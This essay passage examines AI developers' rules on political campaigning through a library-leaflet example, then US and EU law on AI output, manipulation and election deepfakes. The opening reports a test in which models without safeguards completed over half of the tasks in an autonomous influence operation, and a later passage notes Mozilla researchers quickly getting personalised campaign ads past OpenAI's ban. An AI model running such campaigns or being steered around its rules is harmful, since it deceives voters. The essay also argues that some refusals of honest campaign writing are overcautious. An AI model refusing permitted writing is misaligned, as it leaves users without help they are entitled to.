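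Another Anthropic test better illustrates why developers worry about scale. The company checked whether its models could plan and run an influence operation (a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content) without a human prompting each step. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. A limit on automated campaigns directly addresses that danger, but it may also restrict people who aren't running influence operations.

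### A leaflet for the library

Suppose five volunteers want to persuade their town, using only true claims, to vote for a ballot measure that would keep the public library open. They can't afford a copywriter, so they ask an AI model to help write a speech, a leaflet, an email to supporters, and separate versions of the leaflet for parents and for pensioners.

| Request | OpenAI's usage policy | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's announced rules |
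|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a public meeting | Allows it | Allows it | Allow it |
| One leaflet, with 2,000 printed copies | Unclear | Allows it | Allow it |
| The same text as an email to 300 supporters | Appears to ban it | Allows it | Allow it |
| Separate leaflets for parents and pensioners | Bans them | Probably tells the model to refuse | Unclear |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy allows the leaflet, which appears on neither the list of permitted uses nor the list of prohibited ones. The leaflet advocates for a ballot measure, and 2,000 copies might count as scaled messaging. But OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution, and five people who write one page and push it through letterboxes are hardly doing that. OpenAI's midterm statement also permits "everyday writing" by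 campaigns, which might include a leaflet.

The email is on the prohibited list, and OpenAI gives no minimum number of recipients. So the volunteers might be allowed to deliver a printed text to 2,000 homes but not to email it to 300 people who signed up for it. The Model Spec doesn't stop ChatGPT from writing either version, since the text addresses a broad audience. The volunteers could easily get a finished email from ChatGPT and then discover that they had broken the rules, and OpenAI can restrict their account for that.

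The versions for parents and pensioners raise problems under both sets of rules. One would mention the children's story hour and the other the large-print books, as any sensible campaigner would. OpenAI's policy calls this segmented messaging. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT might conclude that the leaflets don't exploit anyone's characteristics "for manipulative purposes" and so help, but OpenAI's sample refusals treat an attempt to influence a demographic group as enough reason to refuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define "voter and campaign targeting". It could mean using personal data to single out voters, which wouldn't cover these leaflets, or it could mean writing any message for a particular group, which would.

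If the town council were going to decide about the library itself, the leaflet would fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning because it would no longer concern a candidate, party or ballot measure. But it might count as lobbying, which OpenAI's policy also bans and its article on campaigning doesn't define. The same is true of a leaflet about an immigration bill. This leaves people who want to influence a law between elections with even less guidance than people who want to win a vote.

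### Would a capability threshold have restricted less?

OpenAI now relies partly on its limits on campaigning instead of a persuasion threshold. A critic could conclude that it therefore restricts more ordinary political speech than the threshold would have. That is mostly right for the volunteers, but OpenAI didn't replace the threshold with the ban. It already banned campaigning before the 2024 elections, when the framework still covered persuasion, and removing persuasion from the framework didn't change the ban.

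When OpenAI dropped the category, its recent models were reportedly rated "Medium". That rating still allowed release, so the threshold would not have blocked any of the volunteers' requests. The campaigning ban prohibits their email and separate leaflets, and perhaps the main leaflet too. So a threshold restricts less speech than the ban as long as models stay below "High".

A model rated "High" would reverse the comparison, at least at first. Under the 2023 rules, the volunteers could not have used the model even to check their spelling unless OpenAI's protections lowered that rating, though they would still have had older models. If the looser rules of April 2025 had still covered persuasion, the safeguards required for release might well have included a ban on scaled campaign messages and a rule against tailoring arguments to voters, which is roughly what OpenAI has now.

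A threshold, however, would have required OpenAI to show that a model was unusually persuasive before limiting what people could do with it. The campaigning ban applies to every OpenAI model, including older, weaker ones that write worse leaflets than campaign volunteers could. The ban also has no obvious end. In 2024 OpenAI presented it as a precaution until the company understood personalised persuasion better, but the next year OpenAI dropped the framework category under which it had committed to measuring persuasion.

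The effect on speech is probably smaller than the written rules suggest, because enforcement has been patchy. OpenAI acted early on against an outside party that pitched ChatGPT for political use, and said it was building a classifier to flag such use, according to Futurism's *This is what it took?* But when the Mozilla Foundation tested the ban after OpenAI's statement on the 2024 elections, its researchers got personalised campaign advertisements from ChatGPT in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's specification 79% of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Another copy of GPT-4.1 was the judge in that comparison, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

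A weakly enforced rule like this still does harm, because it mainly restrains people who try to obey it. The volunteers may read the policy, decide that it forbids their email and write the email themselves, while a less careful campaign gets ChatGPT to write 50 versions and never hears from OpenAI.

### Why a private company's rules can be a free-speech problem

OpenAI is a private company, so it doesn't violate the First Amendment by declining to write a leaflet. The amendment limits what American governments may do. But people can lose much of their practical ability to speak without any government being involved.

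Balkin (2023), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, bases *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* on this distinction. He treats freedom of speech as a political value broader than the rights courts enforce. Whether people can express themselves and hear others also depends on technology, economic and social structure, and private power. Companies own most of the infrastructure for online speech, so their rules now matter more to many speakers than constitutional law does. Balkin expects these companies to use the First Amendment to resist regulation, including regulation that would protect their users' freedom to speak.

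Balkin is mainly concerned with social media, search engines and broadband. AI models differ in an important way, because a model that refuses a request withholds help with writing something rather than removing speech that already exists, as a social network does when it deletes a post. But his account of how companies think about speech fits AI developers uncomfortably well. He argues that the older view of speech as an exchange of ideas between individuals with rights is giving way to one in which companies treat it like an infection or a pollutant, with effects they can measure, predict and reduce. OpenAI's 2023 scale graded an op-ed by how strongly it would influence people, without taking into account anyone's right to publish it.

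Balkin wants governments to regulate the business models of digital companies, and he wants societies to rebuild the professions and institutions that produce knowledge. This differs from the remedy that proponents of the free-speech objection recommend. A reader could accept everything Balkin says about private power and still want AI developers to act against manipulation, as long as someone could hold them accountable for how they did it.

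The argument from private power is stronger partly because so many people use these models. OpenAI describes its models as serving hundreds of millions of users. If a local newspaper refuses letters about the library, the volunteers lose one outlet, but if a model used by much of the town won't help with political emails, everyone there who relies on it for writing is affected. The people who set the rule may also see political speech differently from the people it applies to. When OpenAI compared the public's judgements of model behaviour with rankings based on its Model Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, including political content.

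A related argument is that democracies try to give citizens a roughly fair chance to influence politics, and a writing tool can narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor campaigns. Suppose the volunteers and their well-funded opponents each want 20 versions of a leaflet, and each version takes two hours to write by hand. Three paid staff can finish the 40 hours of work in under two days, while five volunteers with two free hours a week each need four weeks. An AI model would let both sides finish in an evening, so a ban on using it to write segmented messages preserves the advantage of the side with staff.

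At a much larger scale, the ban may help the poorer side. Without it, both campaigns could generate a personal letter to each of 50,000 voters for almost nothing, but only the richer one could afford the data and the postage. A developer that cared about political equality might therefore forbid the 50,000 letters and allow the 20 leaflets. OpenAI's definition mentions scale, but its ban on segmented messages sets no threshold below which a small campaign is exempt.

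Critics also complain that the rules are opaque. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its usage policy with a list of changes, explaining its political restrictions in a separate article, publishing much of what it tells its models to do, and letting users appeal against enforcement. But these documents don't quite match. Bernard points out that the formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while the midterm statement objects only to messaging at scale. The public version of the Model Spec may also leave out details.

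Earlier rules caused the same confusion. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, says that they explicitly prohibited political uses such as generating fundraising emails. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". OpenAI revised the wording after the newspaper contacted it, but few volunteers could get a rule clarified that way.

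OpenAI also reserves the right to exempt approved partners from some of its restrictions, case by case, depending on the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards offered. Its example is national security, and nothing suggests that it has exempted a favoured party from the campaigning ban. But a rule that treats all sides alike is less reassuring if the company can choose whom to exempt.

The last part of the argument is that AI companies have political interests of their own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have supported Leading the Future, an outside group involved in AI politics, but OpenAI says they did so as individuals and that the company doesn't direct the group.

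These statements answer the charge that OpenAI is buying elections, but not the charge that it has a stake in political debate. The company says it will keep arguing for its preferred AI policies, and in its midterm statement it endorses two bills in Congress on AI and elections. Its usage policy forbids customers to use ChatGPT for lobbying, so a citizens' group that wants stricter AI laws than OpenAI does can't use it to lobby for them. The ban applies equally to groups on OpenAI's side, so it is viewpoint-neutral among customers. But it does little to hinder OpenAI, which has its own staff to make its case.

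Some people inside these companies share the general worry. In March 2025 Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why the company was relaxing its rules on generating images. She wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). She wanted OpenAI to move from blanket refusals towards a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm, and to be humble about how much it didn't know.

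Her principle allows some limits, since someone at the company still has to decide what counts as real-world harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the ban on campaign emails, which is a blanket rule about a sensitive subject. If humility is a reason to trust a user who wants a strange picture, it should also be a reason to trust five people campaigning to save a library.

### Can users simply go elsewhere?

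Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks this reply has become stronger. When OpenAI was the only company with models worth using, he felt it was pushing San Francisco's cultural values on the world. By 2025, organisations in many countries could produce capable models. The library volunteers can take their email to Claude, because Anthropic treats ordinary campaign content as legitimate. They can also take it to xAI's Grok, which will even endorse candidates, according to a newspaper that Bernard cites, or run a downloadable model on their own computer.

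The reply that users can switch to another model works well for OpenAI's present ban, since few of its main competitors seem to share it. It would work much less well if the companies adopted similar rules, as they might after a scandal or under pressure from the same politicians. Until September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had broad bans on campaigning. Someone who uses a model through another company's product may also find it harder to switch, and may not know which developer's rules caused the refusal.

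If honest campaigners can easily switch to another model, so can fraudsters and the organisers of influence operations. A company therefore can't claim both that its ban protects democracy from these groups and that the ban doesn't hurt honest users because other models are just as good. The company's best answer is that the ban slows down careless wrongdoers and keeps the company from taking part. That may justify refusing to invent fake voters, but it is a weak reason to refuse to write an honest email.

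### Is refusing to help the same as silencing?

A human speechwriter can turn down a candidate without violating anyone's freedom of speech. The volunteers can still write, print and deliver whatever they like, and people ran campaigns long before ChatGPT existed. This seems to refute the claim that a single refusal is censorship.

OpenAI's Model Spec calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and the company doesn't usually present ChatGPT as a speechwriter who might refuse work on principle. If a word processor refused to save documents about elections, its users would rightly feel that the manufacturer was interfering with their speech, even though they could still write by hand. An AI model is somewhere between a speechwriter and a word processor, because it contributes wording and arguments that a word processor doesn't. The more people use models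 for all their writing, the more a model's refusal resembles the word processor's.

How the company refuses matters as well. If it declines to help anyone with campaign emails, it leaves the two sides about where they were, apart from their difference in resources. Helping only one side would change the contest, even if neither side had a right to the help. Suspending an account goes further than either, since one political email could lead to the volunteers losing the tool they use to do the library's accounts and write their own job applications.

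### Does a developer have views and liabilities of its own?

The people in a company don't have to work for every cause, and in some countries the company may have constitutional rights of its own. It can also face lawsuits and public anger over what its model writes. OpenAI says that one purpose of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

This justifies refusing to forge an endorsement, impersonate a candidate or invent letters from voters, where the company could share the blame for a deception. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to help with an honest leaflet. Hardly anyone would think that OpenAI had taken a position on a town library because the volunteers used ChatGPT, just as hardly anyone would blame the maker of the printer. Anthropic has similar reasons to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but it has chosen to accept the risk of allowing campaign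 content.

OpenAI and Anthropic also can't easily defend a one-sided refusal by saying they are entitled to their opinions, because they have told users that their models won't take sides. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. An AI company could instead support a party openly, as a newspaper can, and users who disliked that would know what they were buying.

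A company worried about its reputation may also change its rules to suit whoever is threatening it. Bernard describes developers under pressure from two sides before the midterms. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, urged technology companies to do more against deceptive election content, while critics on the right accused AI companies of building models biased against conservatives. A developer that tightens or loosens its rules to satisfy either side is still using its own discretion, but the resulting rule may reflect political pressure more than the company's own judgment.

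## What does free-speech law say, and what changes when governments step in?

The First Amendment binds only governments, so the library volunteers can't use it against OpenAI for declining to write their email. They probably could use it against a state that ordered OpenAI to decline, even though OpenAI's refusal would leave them without the email in both cases.

### Can a company's refusal be protected speech?

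The First Amendment may even protect OpenAI's right to refuse. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts, and the trade association NetChoice sued. The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent both back to the lower courts because, as the Free Speech Center's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)* explains, NetChoice had to show that a substantial number of the laws' applications were unconstitutional. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, quoted by Lawfare, said that platforms receive First Amendment protection to the extent that they "create expressive products". She rejected Texas's argument that it could correct the political balance of what platforms carried.

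Lawyers disagree about how far this protection goes. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that the Court signalled protection only for decisions that enforce a platform's own content and community guidelines. OpenAI has a decent argument even on that reading, because its Model Spec contains a published rule against the targeted manipulation of political views, which closely resembles a community guideline. A refusal caused by a quirk of training that nobody at OpenAI chose or knew about would be harder to defend as the company's expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful.

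The question isn't settled even for social networks. Masnick (2026) reports that in June the Florida judge refused to rule for either side without a trial, though the judge again described content moderation as protected.

*Moody* makes it harder to turn the free-speech objection into a lawsuit. A state that ordered OpenAI to write the volunteers' email might itself violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to produce a political message it had chosen not to produce. The objection is therefore mainly about what developers ought to do, and American courts are unlikely to enforce it against them.

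### Is AI output speech, and whose?

*Moody* was about companies that arrange other people's posts, but a chatbot writes new text. No American court has issued a final, binding ruling on whether the First Amendment protects that text.

The best-known attempt to have a chatbot's output treated as protected speech came in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy's suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Its developer, Character Technologies, asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it.

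This combination puzzled many lawyers. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking. Character AI had focused on listeners' rights, perhaps because calling itself the publisher could have exposed it to other claims, such as defamation. The post calls this arguing "in the passive voice" because it defends the content without identifying who created it.

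Conway also separated defects in the app from the ideas expressed in it, and let the product-liability claims go ahead only as far as they concerned defects such as missing age checks and reporting tools. According to Goldman's blog, this distinction fails because nobody can discuss what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it communicates. That seems too strong for age checks, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It is a better criticism of a claim that a chatbot was too affectionate or too convincing.

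*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the case.

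FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. Several concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that she has told the court OpenAI can't rely on the First Amendment. By late November, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss several amended suits, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

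Before any of these rulings, the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, though not because a model has rights of its own. They say the rights at stake belong to three groups: developers, whose choices about training and instructions shape what the model writes; users, who write things of their own with the model's help; and listeners, who have a right to receive information and ideas, whoever or whatever produced them.

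Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A developer trains a model that can produce almost any sentence, but doesn't know or endorse the sentence a user receives. Salib concludes that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through that sentence. He worries mainly that constitutional protection would block laws against dangerous output, such as help with a pandemic weapon.

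His argument works badly for the library leaflet. The volunteers choose the cause, supply the facts, edit the draft and put their names on it, so the leaflet is theirs by the time it is delivered. His argument works better for a chatbot that argues with a stranger for an hour and chooses each argument in response to what the stranger has just said. No one selects or reads those arguments before the stranger sees them. Safety researchers tend to worry most about this kind of persuasion, and the case for protecting it depends heavily on the listener.

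The listener's right does not depend on there being a human speaker who also has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, so the foreign publishers' rights didn't matter. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the *Garcia* case, relies partly on this right. It warns that without any protection for chatbot output, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

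But a right to hear arguments doesn't obviously include a right to be deceived by them. In *Machine Manipulation* (2024), which is about the algorithms that select what people see on social media, Alec Peters argues that an AI editor does not serve the values the First Amendment exists to protect. If the law protects a chatbot's words to preserve listeners' freedom to think for themselves, that reason is weak when the chatbot undermines that freedom. David Strauss excluded lies from his persuasion principle for much the same reason.

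The answer affects both laws that forbid certain model outputs and laws that require them. More than one row of the table can apply to the same text.

| Whose right is at stake | A law that forbids the output | A law that requires the output |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Restricts the developer's speech | Compels the developer to speak |
| The user's | Restricts the user's speech | Leaves the user's speech alone |
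| The listener's | Restricts what people may hear | Usually gives people more to hear |
| Nobody's | Meets no First Amendment obstacle | Meets no First Amendment obstacle |

Under the last row, a legislature could ban manipulative output without meeting the strict tests that apply to speech, which may appeal to people who want governments to act against AI manipulation. But the next legislature could then decide which opinions count as manipulative, which is what EFF fears.

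### How does American law treat lies and manipulation?

Even if a court decides that AI output is speech, governments could still restrict some of it under exceptions to the First Amendment. Manipulation as such isn't one of those exceptions, and neither is lying.

The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a local water district board member, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against lying about military decorations. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that, under this decision, a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. He added that it would be a further step to hold that lies deserve as much protection as the truth.

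Fraud is different because it requires more than a lie. Roughly, a victim must show that someone knowingly made a false statement about something important to get her to rely on it, that she did rely on it, and that she lost something as a result. If the library volunteers falsely told donors that their money would buy books, and then spent it on a party, they could be liable for fraud. They probably would not be liable for falsely telling voters that the measure would cost nothing, even if the claim won votes.

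Two Supreme Court cases about charity fundraisers show how narrow the exception for fraud is. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court rejected a North Carolina law that limited the share of donations professional fundraisers could keep as a fee. The state saw high fees as a sign of fraud, but an honest fundraiser for an unpopular cause may also have high costs. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for telling donors specific falsehoods about where the money went. A state may therefore punish specific lies, but it may not ban a practice merely because liars often use it. OpenAI's ban on separate leaflets for parents and pensioners similarly treats tailoring as a sign of manipulation, so a state that copied it would conflict with the reasoning in *Riley*.

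American law is much stricter about advertising. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about a ban on promotional advertising by electricity companies, the Supreme Court set out a test with four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment doesn't protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
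3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

An advertisement that misleads fails the first step of the commercial-speech test, even if every sentence in it is true. A government may therefore act against an insurer whose chatbot uses carefully selected facts to frighten customers into buying useless cover. It generally can't apply that test to a leaflet that frightens voters about a ballot measure in the same way, because the leaflet doesn't propose a sale. American law restricts deception least in politics, where the free-speech objection is also strongest.

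### Election deepfakes

Several states have tried to restrict political deepfakes anyway. Deepfakes are realistic images, video or audio of events that never happened. Most of the laws that courts have examined on free-speech grounds have failed, even though deepfakes ought to be easy to restrict, since a forged recording is false in a way that a forecast about a bill is not.

The leading case arose from a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. Kohls makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", and in this one an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. On 2 October Judge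 John Mendez blocked one of the laws, AB 2839, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024).

The law covered audio and video that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered false depictions of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received such material could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

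Mendez accepted that deepfakes can deceive voters and that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But the state's law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate and not ones that helped, and it punished false images that lowered confidence in an election but not those that raised it. He called such distinctions the "essence of viewpoint discrimination". The law did not name a party or an ideology, and both parties' candidates could have used it, but defining the harm as damage to a candidate was enough to build in a viewpoint.

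California replied that the law targeted falsehoods meant to deceive viewers and manipulate voters. Mendez answered that under *Alvarez* an intent to "deceive and manipulate" isn't enough. Unlike fraud, the state's offence required neither reliance nor actual injury. He considered a "reasonably likely" harm to someone's electoral prospects too speculative, and he also objected that the law "attempts to stifle speech before it occurs or actually harms anyone".

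AI developers restrict speech in advance whenever a model refuses to write something, and they do it on less evidence than a court would have. This doesn't break any law, but Mendez's reasons for distrusting advance restrictions don't depend entirely on who imposes them.

The same court suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could prohibit false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could target demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or allow only candidates harmed by unprotected false speech to sue. It could also encourage fact-checking or pay for public education about AI. The state's expert had said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez was more impressed by evidence that social network users were already labelling them.

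Later rulings have mostly gone the same way. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge, Shanlyn Park, struck down Hawaii's law, as Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026) reports. The law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing voting behaviour. In a passage quoted in Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win*, Park objected that the law didn't require actual harm and relied instead on an assessment of risk that reflected "the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency". Someone could make the same complaint about a developer's safety team, which also assesses risks before any harm happens.

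Former Montana state senator Dan Bartel sent out mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The state prohibits AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. In September a federal judge found the law probably unconstitutional, MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports. MediaPost describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements, so, like California's law, it restricts unflattering images of candidates but not flattering ones.

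Under a Minnesota law that is still in force, it is a crime for people to share what they know is a deepfake shortly before an election, intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because a challenger had waited 16 months to ask, not because it found the law constitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X, Elon Musk's social network, has brought a separate free-speech challenge. The judge had not ruled on that challenge when she narrowed X's case, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

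California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes. It also failed, but Legal Newsline reports that Mendez relied on Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for users' posts. California has appealed the ruling, which doesn't help much with chatbots because lawyers still argue about whether Section 230 covers text a company's own model writes.

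### Europe's rules on manipulation

In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets governments restrict it when necessary in a democratic society. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on all paid political advertising on television and radio. An American court would almost certainly strike down such a ban.

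The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons".
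- It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour harmfully by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation.

The conditions exclude most political argument. An honest leaflet doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, and even a dishonest one is covered only if it leads to significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a vote won by deception doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The Act's preamble also states that common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

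Two features would still trouble an American judge. The ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to. It also applies to harm that is only "reasonably likely", the phrase Mendez objected to in California's law. But Article 5 doesn't mention candidates, elections or any other topic, so it avoids the bias that led the court to strike down AB 2839. Politics would enter only if an official brought it in when judging which decisions are harmful.

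Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and its penalties have applied since August 2025. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) helps developers of the most capable models meet their duty under the Act to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

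That list is looser than the wording of Article 5. It puts persuasion beside deception as a means of distortion, and it includes beliefs as well as behaviour. Its scope therefore depends on what "distortion" means. A developer could reasonably read the code as covering only deception and hidden influence. A more nervous developer might conclude that a model which changes many people's minds on immigration is a systemic risk simply because it is persuasive. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale treated persuasiveness as a risk in this way.

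Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are compulsory, and a company that doesn't follow the code has to show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

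These duties help to explain why OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* after dropping persuasion from its older one.

### The American order on neutral AI

In the United States, the federal government has pushed in nearly the opposite direction. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily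 see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to update their purchasing rules by March 2026 and to require neutrality in their contracts. Agencies are supposed to judge compliance from documents such as a developer's usage policy and its description of the model, without demanding the model itself. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the neutrality terms, the order lets the government charge the vendor for the cost of shutting the model down.

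A government may choose what it buys, just as it may choose one history textbook over another for a military academy. The order doesn't cover the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude, and it doesn't stop a model from writing a partisan leaflet on request. But training separate models for one customer is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts may change its main model, and the terms of the purchase would then affect its other users too. However, the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that the government could not use funding conditions to control what recipients said outside the programme it was paying for.

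The order itself isn't neutral, since the only dogma it names comes from one side of American politics. An official could cite its text to punish left-wing bias but would have to argue by analogy to punish right-wing bias.

The EU uses "manipulate" for what an AI system does to the listener, while the American order uses it for what a developer does to the system's answers. A developer could therefore train its model to refuse emotionally charged messages about migrants, tell EU regulators that this reduces harmful manipulation, and then have to convince US officials that it isn't enforcing an ideology.

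### Jawboning

Government officials can pressure a private company to suppress or promote speech without a law or a contract. This informal pressure is called jawboning, and it can be as simple as a letter from an official who could cause problems for the company.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may argue and criticise but may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court threw out a claim that federal officials had pressed social networks to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused the removals.

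That would be even harder to prove against an AI developer. A deleted post has a date, so someone can compare it with the emails officials sent that week. If a company slightly changes its training after meeting with a senator, no user can show what leaflet the model would otherwise have written, and probably nobody at the company can either.

FIRE argued against government pressure in both cases. It has also proposed a law that would make federal officials disclose their contacts with social media companies about users' posts. Extending the proposal to contacts with AI developers would take little effort and would not require anyone to decide which requests were coercive. Disclosure would do less about threats officials make in public. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly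 ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Senator Mark Warner's request that companies do more against deceptive election content was much milder, but he votes on their regulation.

Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, has similar worries about Europe. He argues that vague duties to reduce risks push large platforms to remove lawful speech, because officials can hint at enforcement without ordering anything. His centre's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. These figures suggest that companies facing legal risk remove more than the law requires, but they don't prove that the law caused the deletions, since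 companies also remove spam and insults to keep their sites pleasant.

### When a voluntary safeguard becomes compulsory

If a state copied OpenAI's rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views and applied it to every AI developer, a court could strike it down. The rule singles out political speech, so the state would have to prove that the restriction served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The state would also have to explain in advance what "targeted manipulation" covers. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke AB 2839, and Mendez counted that against the law.

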